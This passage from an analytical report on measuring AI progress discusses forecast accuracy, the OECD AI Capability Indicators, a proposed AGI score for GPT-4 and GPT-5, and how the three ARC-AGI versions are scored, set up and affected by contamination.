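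Even accurate fractions would not give a date for human-level AI. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* notes that human-level AI might need only a few subfields, or might need some that do not exist yet. Grace and her colleagues asked a similar question in 2023, but about the time since each respondent had started working in their area, typically about five years. The median projection was 19 years to human level, compared with centuries in Hanson's survey. A straight-line projection assumes that the pace respondents remember will continue, and the 2023 respondents had mostly seen rapid progress, while Hanson's had looked back over two decades that included slower years.

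### Eighteen months of forecasts

Short-term forecasts are easier to score, and in October 2026 Todd scored a collection of them against what had happened over the previous 18 months. Many came from LEAP, a panel he had joined in August 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes it as monthly surveys of computer scientists, economists, technologists and the general public. Todd found that superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) and the public had underestimated AI the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic. When they said something would take six months, it usually took between six and 18.

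| What was forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
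| Solving a famous open problem in mathematics | AI researchers in 2024: about 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster missed by more. LEAP's forecast for mathematics was much better than the 2024 survey's but still too cautious. LEAP gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve or help solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. Todd had given such a solution a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

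He blames two mistakes for his early misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, and he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated percentage points as equal steps, when a rise from 2 to 4 percent is about as large an advance as one from 10 to 20. This comparison fits the logistic curve used for school tests, on which the two rises correspond to ability gains of 0.7 and 0.8 units, while a rise from 10 to 12 percent corresponds to only 0.2.

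Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI might arrive by 2030, so he has some interest in finding that others underestimated the pace of progress, although he reports his own misses openly. A different set of forecasts can lead to the opposite conclusion. AI Forecast Ledger, which tracks the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by August 2026. Four had failed because the predicted change did not come in time, including predictions that radiologists would become obsolete and that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Prominent predictions tend to be bold, so this sample is biased too. The two collections are still fairly consistent, since the worst underestimates concern tests and mathematics and several of the failed predictions concern jobs. Todd also notes that most forecasters rightly expected no large effect on employment or economic output so far.

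His misses are also not independent. Much of what he scored depends on how quickly the leading models improved, so a single unexpected acceleration would make nearly all the forecasts too low. Eighteen months of such misses are good evidence that people underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, but much weaker evidence that they will do so again.

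## Ability-by-ability ratings: the OECD indicators and a proposed definition of AGI

A list of 32 tasks shows what AI can do, but rarely why it succeeds at one task and fails at another. In 2025 two groups tried to rate the underlying abilities. The OECD, which had earlier asked experts about single test questions, rated AI on nine scales ranging from language to robotics. Four months later, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches the mental range and skill of a well-educated adult, and proposed a test for it. GPT-4 scored 27 percent and GPT-5 scored 57 percent.

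### Nine scales with five levels

The OECD released its AI Capability Indicators on June 3, 2025, as a beta version open to comment. The OECD says more than 50 experts worked on them over five years. Several had also rated AI on PIAAC. Art Graesser and Yvette Graham helped write the language scale, Ken Forbus the problem-solving scale, Anthony Cohn the vision scale, and José Hernández-Orallo the scale for metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking.

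The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* explains why the project rates abilities instead of tasks. A modern economy has tens of thousands of work tasks, and most of them draw on several abilities that AI may acquire at different times. Level 1 of each scale covers problems that AI solved long ago, such as finding web pages by keyword. Level 5 covers every aspect of the corresponding human ability. The ratings describe the best systems of November 2024.

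| Ability | Level | What the rating rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | GPT-4o and similar models, at the bottom of the level |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | The design of generative AI systems |
| Vision | 3 | 120 applications and 32 component abilities |
| Creativity | 3 | The game-playing program AlphaZero |
| Problem solving | 2 | Symbolic systems, such as planning programs |
| Social interaction | 2 | GPT-4o and Sony's robot dog AIBO |
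| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | Language models, tested on three benchmarks |
| Manipulation | 2 | Robot arms in controlled factory settings |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | Delivery robots and industrial automation |

Every rating is a 2 or a 3, but this reveals little about AI. The OECD put the steps AI had already taken at the lower levels of its scales and the remaining steps at the upper ones, so the best systems were bound to land near the middle, as its *Overview of current AI capabilities* acknowledges. A 3 in both vision and language doesn't mean that the two are equally advanced, or that AI has covered three fifths of the distance to human ability.

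### How language came to level 3

The language scale combines six dimensions: the meaning a system can handle, the modalities it works in (such as text and speech), the number of languages, and its abilities to draw on knowledge, to reason and to learn. The OECD describes all six together at each level.

| Level | Language ability | Typical task |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Matches keywords in one language, following rules that people wrote | Keyword search |
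| 2 | Produces grammatical sentences and solves basic problems, using knowledge from a single collection of texts | Working out sentence structure |
| 3 | Reliably interprets and produces correct meanings, with some logic and social reasoning, in most modalities | Scoring essays |
| 4 | Interprets context, handles all modalities and some languages with few written sources, and learns continuously | Dialogue |
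| 5 | Captures style, tone and humour, thinks critically, and learns any language from a small amount of data | Describing videos |

Researchers have devised thousands of language tests of about 40 types. The raters sampled half of the types, looked at one or more major benchmarks for each, and matched results to levels on the scale where they could. They warn that the level of a type of task may change when researchers make its benchmark harder. Anyone repeating the rating would therefore need a list of the benchmarks used the first time.

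To earn a level, AI must "consistently and reliably possess most aspects" of its description. The experts placed large language models on the threshold between levels 2 and 3. The models reasoned poorly, made things up and could not learn while in use, but they did most of what level 3 requires, which was enough for a 3. Apple's Siri, judged weaker on knowledge, reasoning and the number of languages, got a low 2.

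The rating depends heavily on the word "most". Elsewhere the OECD gives a stricter rule, under which AI at a given level can robustly reproduce all aspects of the ability up to that level, although a particular system may lack some. A strict reader could put the language models of 2024 at level 2. The short description of level 3 in the OECD's summary table also requires "advanced" logical and social reasoning, while the full description requires only "some forms" of it. A higher rating is arguable too, because the typical task for level 4 is dialogue, which ChatGPT was built for. Level 3 is a sensible compromise, but a second panel could choose a different level from the same evidence.

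### Ratings without benchmarks

Benchmarks for language and vision go back decades, but few exist for creativity and social interaction. For those two abilities, the OECD's experts studied individual systems and used their own judgement where evidence was missing.

For social interaction, the OECD indicators compared well-known systems on seven dimensions, including embodiment, social memory and the ability to read other people. GPT-4o and AIBO both reached level 2. GPT-4o had a strong social memory but no body or sense of identity, while AIBO had a body and a basic identity but solved only simple social problems. The ratings for knowledge, learning and memory were based on what each system's design implied it could store, retrieve and learn. This method is reasonable where a design rules something out, but it can't show how well a system does what its design allows.

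The researchers who rated vision had much more evidence. They sampled 120 of more than 600 applications and found half at level 2, many at levels 1 and 3, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also rated 32 component abilities, such as detecting objects or analysing motion, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT. The two exercises gave similar results. They rated vision at level 3, the highest level with robust performance, because the three applications at level 4 were too few and too unreliable to raise the rating. They had chosen applications that worked fairly well, so the sample represents good vision systems rather than typical attempts.

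Hernández-Orallo and his co-author rated how much metacognition each question in three benchmarks demands, then looked at how models performed as the demand rose. The scale covers only the self-monitoring a task requires. A level 1 example is a robot that has to say how long a lactose-free soup will take to cook, and a level 5 example is an assistant that has to find a file whose name refers to an eclipse and e-mail it to someone. The robot's job is harder overall, but the assistant's rates higher because it has to decide when a name is close enough and when to give up.

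The creativity rating is the weakest as a baseline. The raters knew of no comprehensive benchmark, so they looked for systems whose products were useful, new and surprising. AI received a 3 because of AlphaZero's unexpected strategies in board games; language models on their own would have received a 2. But the AlphaZero paper dates from 2017, so a panel using the same scale that year could also have given AI a 3, even though language models at the time could hardly write a coherent story. The rating would then have stayed the same through seven years of progress in generative AI.

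The problem-solving rating has the same defect. Planning programs set it at level 2 because they outperform people on precisely defined problems such as logistics. The OECD's *From PISA to AI* puts language models at level 1, because they are brittle and make things up. If language models had reached level 2 a year later, the published rating would not have changed. Rating the best system of any kind is a fair way to describe the state of the art, but an assessor who wants to measure change should rate each type of system separately.

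### What the reviewers objected to

In late 2024, 25 researchers from AI, psychology and education reviewed the scales. Some looked at the whole framework and others at scales in their own field. The limitations they identified, as listed by the OECD, include missing abilities, inconsistent use of benchmarks, overlap between scales and no clear treatment of several AI agents working together. The scales also compare AI with different groups of people. In creativity, level 4 matches the general population and level 5 requires work on a par with world-class creators, whereas in vision, level 5 is ordinary human sight.

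The objection about human comparisons matters most for later measurements. The OECD has suggested that level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for AGI, but AI would then have to match an ordinary person in vision and a famous artist in creativity. If the OECD makes the human comparisons consistent across scales, some ratings may change even if AI's abilities don't.

Overlap between the scales causes similar trouble. The knowledge scale puts fixing hallucination, the tendency of language models to state falsehoods as facts, at level 5. The language scale also puts the critical thinking needed to fix it at level 5, but the metacognition scale puts critical evaluation of one's own knowledge at level 3. The OECD says these differences reflect the authors' differing views of how hard the problem is, and that a later version may need to reconcile them.

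The OECD largely accepted the criticism. It refined the scales before publishing the beta, opened an online repository where researchers can submit tests, and promised a fuller version. The OECD writes that its technical report details the methods and addresses the first feedback from computer scientists and policy makers. The report also contains a draft scale for consciousness that the OECD left out of the beta. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, summarises the report as placing creativity among AI's weak areas, although the beta gives creativity the same 3 as language. They probably differ because language models lag behind AlphaZero on the creativity scale.

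The OECD planned to first update the ratings at the beginning of 2026, start monthly expert surveys the same year, and begin developing new tests in 2027. In June 2026, the page for its project *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Skills* showed neither new ratings nor a full version. The delay matters because the beta's cut-off came just before a major change. The experts had judged an early preview of OpenAI's o1, one of the first models trained to reason at length before answering, still too brittle for level 3 in problem solving. The OECD left o1's successor, o3, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to the next edition.

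### From levels to occupations

The OECD did, however, use the scales to measure how exposed occupations are to AI. It introduced a database of occupations at its April 2026 conference session, *AI's Implications for work*, and published the resulting measure on May 26. The measure compares the ability levels an occupation requires with the levels AI has reached, and expresses the difference as an AI Capability Gap index. A small gap means current AI comes close to what the job requires, which the OECD interprets as higher potential exposure over the next five to ten years.

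The OECD's *Policy use cases for the AI Capability Indicators* illustrates the method with a teacher who adapts lessons to pupils' needs. The OECD tentatively judged that this task requires level 5 in language, level 5 in social interaction and level 4 in problem solving. AI was rated 3, 2 and 2 on these abilities, so it falls short by two, three and two levels.

Clerical work has the smallest gap in the 2026 results. Wealth Professional's *OECD maps AI’s biggest job risks but could there be an upside?* gives the index for other groups: 2.0 for production jobs, 2.5 for food preparation and serving, 2.6 for sales, 5.8 for both legal occupations and teaching, and 6.4 for community and social services. On an index with this range, a one-level change on one scale could matter a great deal. If AI's language rating rose from 3 to 4, the gap would shrink for every occupation that needs more than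 level 3 and stay the same for the rest.

A single total can also hide which missing ability prevents a machine from doing a job. A machine that is one level short on three scales may get the same total as one that is three levels short on a single scale, but the second could be useless without a person beside it. The gap for food preparation is low, even though robots still fail most household tasks. The index is better suited to comparing broad groups of occupations than to deciding whether AI can do a particular job.

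Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports the OECD's warning that its measure does not predict automation or job loss, which also depend on costs, regulation and employers' choices. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) told readers that much of the clerical workforce faced displacement "now", which the OECD had not said. The word "now" is also a problem because, if the OECD used the published ratings unchanged, the index describes AI as it was 18 months earlier.

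### Ten abilities at ten percent each

Hendrycks, one of the OECD's mathematics specialists in 2022, took his list of abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which grew out of a century of psychological research on how people's test scores correlate. People who do well on one vocabulary test usually do well on others, for example, and psychologists treat such a cluster as evidence of a common ability. The theory sorts mental ability into broad groups, each containing many narrow abilities. Hendrycks and colleagues, including the CHC researcher Kevin McGrew, adapted ten broad abilities and gave each a tenth of the total.

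| Ability (maximum 10 points) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory: storing | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory: retrieving | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

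Each ability's score is the sum of scores for smaller parts. Reading and writing has one point for recognising letters and three each for reading comprehension, writing and correct usage. GPT-4 got 0, 2, 3 and 1 on these parts, in that order, for a total of 6. It had trouble identifying the letters inside words, and it could not process enough text at once to read or proofread long documents. GPT-5 no longer had these problems and got all ten points.

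Most of the points depend on a pass mark. A model earns both points for common sense only if it exceeds 85 percent on one benchmark of everyday physical knowledge and 80 percent on another about ordinary morality. For science, it earns one point if it gets the top grade of 5 in one subject on the American Advanced Placement exams, which high-school pupils take for college credit, and both points if it does so in two or more. For long documents, accuracy above 55 percent on the benchmark LongBench v2 counts as a sign of proficiency if the model also rarely makes things up.

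A pass mark turns gradual improvement into jumps. A rise from 54 to 56 percent on LongBench v2 could add a point to a model's score, while a rise from 56 to 90 would add nothing. GPT-4's zero in reasoning therefore probably doesn't mean that it could never solve a logic puzzle. GPT-5's 10 in mathematics leaves out even more, since the test ends at about the level of school competitions and basic calculus. That score had already reached its maximum in 2025, so it can't rise to reflect the open research problems that AI solved in 2026.

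The 30-point gap between the two models comes from seven abilities. Twelve of those points are for vision, hearing and the parts of working memory that use images or combine the senses, where GPT-4 scored zero because the version tested took only text. This gain is real progress in what the product could do, but it isn't evidence of better thinking. Its size also depends on which version of GPT-4 is assessed. OpenAI released image input to GPT-4 users in late 2023, so a version from the end of that year might have scored a few points in vision.

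### Other weights

The total score is a weighted average, the sum of w × s over all abilities, where s is the share of available points a model earns on an ability and w is that ability's weight. The weights add up to 1. Hendrycks and colleagues gave each ability a weight of 0.1 to reward breadth, and they say other choices could be reasonable. The following totals use their published scores with different weights.

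| Weights | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, as published | 27% | 57% | 30 |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics make up half | 36% | 68% | 32 |
| Speed left out | 27% | 60% | 33 |
| Storing memories counts double | 25% | 52% | 27 |
| Storing memories makes up half | 15% | 32% | 17 |

GPT-5's score ranges from 32 to 68 percent depending on how the abilities are weighted, so "57 percent of the way to AGI" is meaningless without the weights. The gain between the two models varies less, staying near 30 points unless a large share of the weight goes to an ability on which both scored zero. The choice of weights therefore matters less for measuring progress than for stating how far AI still has to go.

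Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, calls the framework a major improvement on narrow leaderboards but objects that it still treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scored 90 percent in speed and zero in memory storage would still get nine points for speed, and Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information should be called generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues had already made nearly the same point, warning that a system could score 90 percent overall and still have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

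That is good advice, but it doesn't justify adding the scores up. The paper compares the mind to an engine limited by its weakest parts, and on that view a high score in mathematics should not make up for a missing memory. One alternative is the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten shares and takes the tenth root. A model with 50 percent in everything would still score 50, but a single zero would bring the total to zero. GPT-4 and GPT-5 would both score zero, which would hide two years of progress. The ten separate scores make a better baseline than either total because they show both the missing abilities and the improvements in others. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) proposes another way of combining the scores.

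### Are these the right abilities?

Basing a definition of AGI on CHC makes it somewhat harder to pick abilities to suit a conclusion, because psychologists developed CHC to describe people, long before anyone argued over language models. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which assesses rival definitions of AGI, credits the framework with fixing its ten abilities in advance, so that no one can quietly drop the ones on which a system fails. But the paper separates the origin of the theory from later decisions that psychology does not settle, such as how to adapt the tests for machines, how to weight them and who certifies the result.

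The same paper identifies two gaps in the definition. The definition treats breadth as covering many abilities, which a system can do without being able to transfer what it knows to unfamiliar conditions. It also doesn't specify whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. A model that solves any problem it is given but never takes one on unprompted could in principle score 100 percent.

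A deeper reason for doubt is that the clusters in CHC come from correlations among people, and machines may not share them. For example, an AI system with a memory added for one purpose may recall yesterday's conversation and still forget a shopping list. Some of the OECD's experts had a similar worry about testing AI with PIAAC. Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that the capabilities of AI systems rise with the computing power used in training. This suggests that machine abilities are related, but not that they fall into the same ten groups as human abilities.

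"A Definition of AGI" deliberately leaves out movement and touch, because it is meant to measure the mind and not the quality of its sensors and motors. It also acknowledges that its examples are in English and lean towards one culture. Leaving out physical skills fits the paper's definition, but it makes the total score a poor guide to what work a system can do. A system could score 100 percent and still be unable to clear a table. The OECD, by contrast, gives two of its nine scales to physical skills.

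"A Definition of AGI" objects to aids that make up for a weakness, which it calls "capability contortions". A model that can read an entire project at once may appear to remember it, and one that looks up facts online may seem to have better recall. The paper argues that such workarounds are expensive, fail on tasks that take weeks, and lead people to misjudge how close AGI is. Employers may not care, since a diary can let a forgetful person do a job they otherwise couldn't, and good notes might do the same for an AI system. Both positions are defensible, but an assessor who repeats the scores has to know which aids the first assessor allowed. For instance, the common-sense questions forbid search, while those on current affairs permit it.

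### The two snapshots as baselines

The choice of categories can affect how much progress an assessment records. The OECD gave AI a single rating, level 3 of 5, for knowledge, learning and memory. Hendrycks and colleagues split these abilities into three categories and gave GPT-5 nine points for knowledge, four for retrieving memories and none for storing new ones. The two assessments largely agree about the technology, since the OECD also notes that AI at level 3 can't learn in real time. But a breakthrough in learning could raise the AGI score by up to ten points, yet might leave the OECD's rating at 3 if AI still didn't meet the other requirements of level 4.

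For language, however, the OECD scale has the advantage. GPT-5 already has all ten points for reading and writing under the proposed definition of AGI, so a model that writes better can't score higher. The OECD scale still has two levels left for AI to reach, with humour, tone and lifelong learning at the top.

AI could go from barely reaching level 3 on an OECD scale to almost reaching level 4 without any change in its published rating. The OECD could capture more of this progress by rating the six language dimensions separately and recording how close each one is to the next level. It would also have to keep the beta wording for at least one more round.

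The AGI score is less precise than it looks. The 57 percent comes with no margin of error, and it partly depends on who does the grading. Hendrycks and colleagues describe their framework as a collection of tasks rather than a fixed dataset, and accept that different people may arrive at different scores. They also expect graders to use the best tests available at the time. This approach guards against contamination and saturation, but it allows both the test items and the graders to change between measurements. A three-point difference between two models graded by different people could easily be noise, but the rise from 27 to 57 percent is too large to explain that way.

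The test setup adds further uncertainty. GPT-5 answered in "Auto" mode, in which the product decides how long to think. More thinking might have raised its score in reasoning and lowered it in speed, so a repeat has to use the same setting or report results from both. The results also lack a human reference score. In the paper, 100 percent stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, not an average graduate. Since the pass marks include top grades on exams, many well-educated adults would score below 100 percent, which makes "57 percent" hard to interpret as a fraction of human ability.

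"A Definition of AGI" predicted in October 2025 that no system was likely to reach 100 percent within a year. Memory storage would be the simplest ability to check first, because both models scored zero on it and any lasting ability to learn would show. A grader would give the newest model the same tasks on several days, first with its notes and search tools and then without them, and ideally retest GPT-5 alongside it.

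*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses finer scales, with 18 rubrics that rate how much each test question demands of particular abilities. The paper applies them to 15 language models and 63 tasks, and predicts well whether a model will succeed on a question it has not seen before. The scales are designed not to saturate, since harder questions can extend them upwards, whereas a pass mark of 55 percent stays fixed as models improve.

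## Replacing a test that AI has solved: the three versions of ARC-AGI

When the best AI systems get nearly everything right on a test, its makers can write a harder one, or keep the old one and check what its scores still mean. The makers of ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that test reasoning on unfamiliar problems, have twice written a harder version. On the second version, OpenAI's o3 scored 3 percent in May 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 percent in November 2026. The third version came out in March 2026, when the leading models scored below 1 percent. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100 percent on it with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3 percent with the standard setup.

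### From puzzles to games

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the first version in 2019. Each puzzle usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require no language or factual knowledge, only basic notions such as counting, symmetry and the idea that objects persist. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help.

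*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes two flaws in this version. The best entry in a 2020 competition solved 20 percent of the hidden puzzles, but all the entries together solved 49 percent, mostly by trying huge numbers of possible rules. Nearly half of the test may therefore have rewarded computing power more than reasoning. The organisers had also used the same 100 hidden puzzles in four competitions and given entrants about 10,000 scores on them. Each score revealed very little about the puzzles, but thousands of scores let teams adjust their programs to the set.

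The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but made the rules harder to find and combine. In one puzzle, the test-taker has to crop the picture to a frame, resize the coloured shapes and fit them into holes of the same shape. In tests by Chollet and colleagues, people took an average of 2.7 minutes per puzzle.

The third version replaces the puzzles with small video games. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, describes them in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The game waits for each move, so quick reflexes don't matter.

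Scores on the first two versions are the share of puzzles solved. On the third, they also depend on how many actions the player needs. If people typically finish a level in h actions and an AI system takes a actions, the system earns (h/a)² for that level, up to a cap slightly above 1. Later levels carry more weight. In a five-level game, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15.

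This rule makes low scores hard to interpret, because a system can finish the first level of every game and still score near zero. A system that finishes every level but takes twice as many actions as people scores 25 percent. One that matches people on the first three of five levels and then gets stuck scores 40 percent. One that finishes only the first level of each game, with 3.7 times as many actions as people, scores 0.5 percent, which was the best result of any leading model at launch.

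### What 100 percent means for people

ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the games is true of its testers as a group, but not of the typical tester. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered only games that at least two of them completed. Even if only one person in five can finish a game, there is a 62 percent chance that at least two out of ten will.

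The human reference scores for the earlier versions have a similar basis. Two people attempted the first version's hidden puzzles and scored 97 and 98 percent. For the second version, ARC Prize paid 407 people to try candidate puzzles and kept those that at least two had solved. The average success rate per puzzle in the final set was 75 percent, which is a better estimate of an ordinary adult's score than 100 percent.

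In the third version, the human baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished it. The baseline excludes people who gave up, though they would score low. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's game logs that the average tester would score 48 percent on the public games. ARC Prize made the hidden games harder, so the average there is probably lower. GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3 percent on the standard setup is therefore well below the official human baseline but above what the average person would score.

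### The dated scores

The next table combines scores from Chollet and colleagues, the *ARC-AGI-3* paper and several ARC Prize pages, mainly *Results*, which lists leading models up to November 20, 2026. The 70.3 percent figure comes from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results that ARC Prize published in December.

| Date | Model | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
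| December 2024 | o3, preview | 75.7% | – | – |
| May 2025 | o3, as released (medium effort) | 53.0% | 3.0% | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 37.6% | – |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | – | – | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 62.7% standard, 99.9% adapted |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 70.3% standard, 100% adapted |

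The table's scores on whichever version was newest at the time fall from 76 percent to 3, rise to 38 and then fall below 1. Both drops come from the switch to a new version, and no system lost any ability. In May 2025, for example, the same o3 model scored 53 percent on the first version and 3 percent on the second.

Reported scores for o3 on the first version also vary widely. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports 75.7 percent for the preview and 87.5 percent when it used 172 times as much computing power. Chollet and colleagues estimate that the first run cost $200 per puzzle and the second $20,000. OpenAI had trained the preview on the public training puzzles, and it later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different model. A baseline described only as "o3's score" could therefore be 53 or 88 percent.

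### Thirty points from the test setup

The gap between GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores on the third version comes from what the model can retain between moves. On the standard setup, it keeps only the notes it writes in its replies. OpenAI found that this setup discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters, the setup also dropped the oldest moves.

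The adapted setup, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses the memory features that a developer builds for its own models. For OpenAI's models, it keeps their private reasoning and summarises long conversations instead of cutting them off. When OpenAI turned on these two settings for GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and it produced a sixth as much text.

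ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two setups on the hidden games at six levels of reasoning effort. Scores range from 17.5 to 62.7 percent on the standard setup and from 96.7 to 99.9 percent with the adapter. The gap is 36 points at the highest effort and 80 at "low", where the model did worse on the standard setup than it did with no reasoning at all. The best run with the adapter cost about $19,000, compared with $26,000 for the best run on the standard setup.

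ARC Prize had a good reason for its plain setup. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build software around the models using three of the public games, then tested this software on the rest. With such software, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game but stayed at 0 on another. ARC Prize concluded that scores obtained with such software partly measure its developers' ingenuity, and that a truly general system should not need it.

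That objection is much weaker against the adapter, which contains no strategy for these games and resembles the way customers use the models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that ARC Prize defended the standard setup as the fair way to compare developers, and that the dispute was about whether ARC Prize had used an outdated OpenAI interface. Both setups are reasonable, since the standard one shows how models perform under identical conditions and the adapter shows what a customer could get out of them. ARC Prize has reported results from both since September.

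Readers can still confuse scores from the two setups, because the *Results* page gives only one number per model. GPT-5.6's 7.78 percent comes from the standard setup, and GPT-6's 99.95 percent comes from the adapter. Comparing them suggests a gain of 92 points in two months. On the standard setup alone, the gain was 55 points, which is still very large. In its launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI gave only the adapter score, writing that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score".

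The setup can also change which model ranks first. According to Faisal, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard setup with 81.2 percent, 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra. On the *Results* page, Fable scores 97.72 percent, slightly behind Astra. Google's Gemini 4 Argon gains even more from its adapter than OpenAI's models do, rising from 49.8 to 97.5 percent.

The launch baseline of under 1 percent describes general models on the standard setup, and AI as a whole could already do better. In the summer of 2025, ARC Prize held a trial competition with three hidden games, and a small program built for the purpose scored 12.58 percent. It learned which actions changed the picture and used that to explore. The games were different, so the two scores can't be compared exactly, but any statement that AI scored below 1 percent in March 2026 should specify the setup.

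### Can the versions be linked?

Many models have been tested on all three versions. ARC Prize's table for June to November 2026 has 19 entries with scores on each. Chollet and colleagues also ran older systems on the second version, including the winner of the 2020 competition, which scored 17 percent on the first version and 1.6 percent on the second.

That comparison shows that the second test is harder, but not how much harder. The systems Chollet and colleagues list scored between 17 and 56 percent on the first version and between 0.9 and 3 percent on the second. They warn that results below 5 percent are mostly noise, so the second version can't separate these older systems any better than a saturated test could.

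Models from 2026 make better anchors because their scores are in the middle of the range, but their results differ from those of older models. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 53.5 percent on the first version, almost the same as o3, but on the second it scored 10.3 percent and o3 scored 3 percent. Some of the difference may be chance. Newer models may also be better at combining rules, or developers may have trained them on puzzles like those in the second version. In either case, the conversion from one version to the other depends on which generation of models an assessor uses.

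Linking the second and third versions is even harder. In July 2026, before ARC Prize reported adapter scores, GPT-5.6 was slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5 on the second version, with 92.5 percent against 90.4 percent, but far behind on the third, with 7.8 percent against 30.2 percent. A statistical index such as the Epoch Capabilities Index puts models on a single scale, so it can't represent this reversal. The third version's games require exploration and memory, which the second version's grid puzzles hardly test.

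Shared puzzles are of little help in comparing the versions. Some candidates for the second version came from unused reserves of the first, but Chollet and colleagues kept already public puzzles in the public set and put new ones mainly in the hidden sets, so the overlap is concentrated where contamination is most likely. The third version has no grid puzzles, so it shares none with the first two.

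Comparisons are safest within one version. On the second version, whose hidden puzzles were meant to stay the same, the best general models went from 3 to 95.8 percent in eighteen months. The score on the third version has reached its maximum, but ARC Prize could still measure improvement on the same games by counting actions, which can keep falling. With the adapter and maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the typical person on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average.

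### Hidden puzzles of a familiar kind

Keeping items secret stops a model from memorising them, but it doesn't stop developers from training on thousands of similar ones. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how a model could write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the solutions by computer and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After the model has trained on millions of such puzzles, a hidden one may contain little that is new to it.

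ARC Prize believes this happened with its first two versions, intentionally or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred in its reasoning to the colours that ARC-AGI assigns to numbers, although the prompt contained only grids of numbers and mentioned neither the colours nor the name of the test. This is convincing evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI material. But we can't tell from it how much that exposure raised the model's score, since the colour code is public and knowing it isn't enough to solve any of the puzzles.

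Results from small specialised systems also support this. Faisal reports that a model with 76 million parameters, tiny by current standards and trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the second version's public leaderboard. Claude Opus 4.5, a general model, scored 37.6 percent in December 2025. The two models have very different abilities despite their similar scores, because the small one was presumably of little use for anything except such puzzles.

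Winning scores in the competition for the second version also rose quickly. The winner scored 24 percent in 2025, at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), and 91.25 percent in 2026. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system that reached 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard with an openly available language model, four graphics cards and no internet connection. It runs several agents that write and test programs for each puzzle, and another that revises their answers. Frieder credits the result to many design and training choices rather than to any single component. The gain since 2025 therefore comes partly from better models and partly from a year of engineering aimed at this one test.

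ARC Prize deliberately made the third version's hidden games unlike its public ones. It published 25 games as a demonstration and kept 110 hidden, whereas the second version had about ten public puzzles for every hidden one. As a result, training on the public games is less useful, and a model's score on them is a weaker predictor of its score on the hidden games.

### Rebuilding an old test

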